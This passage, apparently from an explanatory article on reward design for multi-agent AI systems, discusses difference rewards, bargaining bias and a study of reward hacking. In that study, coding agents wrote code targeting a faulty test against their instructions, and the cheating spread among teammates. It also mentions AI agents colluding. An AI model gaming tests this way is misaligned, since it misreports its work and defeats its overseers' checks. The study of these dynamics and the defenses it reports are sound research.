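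At the easiest level, the heroes that only negotiated drew the monster's attacks once in three games. With the full method, they did so 17 times, sparing the team 300 points of damage each time. They also did far more damage to the monster. Based on the damage totals, they did enough to defeat it in eight of the nine games with the full method and in none with negotiation alone.

These results don't show that Shapley values caused the gains. In the formula that Hua and colleagues give for the final shares, agent i's share uses the same number for every coalition, the total reward minus the reward without agent i. The weights add up to 1, so the share equals that number, which is a difference reward. In the lever example, the formula gives each agent 9, a total of 18 when there is only 9 to share. The agents still had to bargain to reach shares that added up to the total. The gains in the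 game may therefore come from the prompts that made agents consider their effects on each other.

Bargaining can also favor agents that argue well. In a simulated software company, the researchers measured each agent's contribution by its code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. On one project, the chief technology officer and the programmer each got 25% of the reward, although the officer's measured contribution was 5–12% and the programmer's was 31–47%. Measured contributions can be wrong too, but if the company wants more code, this split would give the programmer little reason to write it.

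### When the measure is wrong

All these methods take the system-level objective as given. If the measured objective differs from what the designer wants, rewards that follow it closely make things worse. In the cartel, joint profit suits the three firms but leaves out the customers. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could help AI agents collude in the same way.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a measure that rewards cheating. AI agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code that targets a particular test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test. The study covered 17 experiments and 20,111 agents,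 most of them running gpt-5.6-luna.

Suppose a designer uses the number of accepted submissions as the system-level objective. Correct code fails the faulty test, so its author's difference reward is 0, while a submission that cheats adds 1 to the count and gives its author a difference reward of 1. The agents therefore learn to cheat, even though the reward works as intended.

The measure influenced the agents even though Vaid didn't train or pay them. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When the instructions added that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not get this sentence. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

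Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. They had seen a method that passed the test. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbors' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

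Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The networks' behavior also varied by problem, and none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the results are weak evidence of how often cheating starts in real teams.

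In one experiment, warnings deterred cheating better before a cheat had been labeled as accepted. After seeing one cheater in an unlabeled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, and to 2 with two warnings. But once the record had labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore suggests that a system should accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before the code is accepted. Hidden tests also make it safer to tie individual rewards to the measured objective, because they bring it closer to the intended one.
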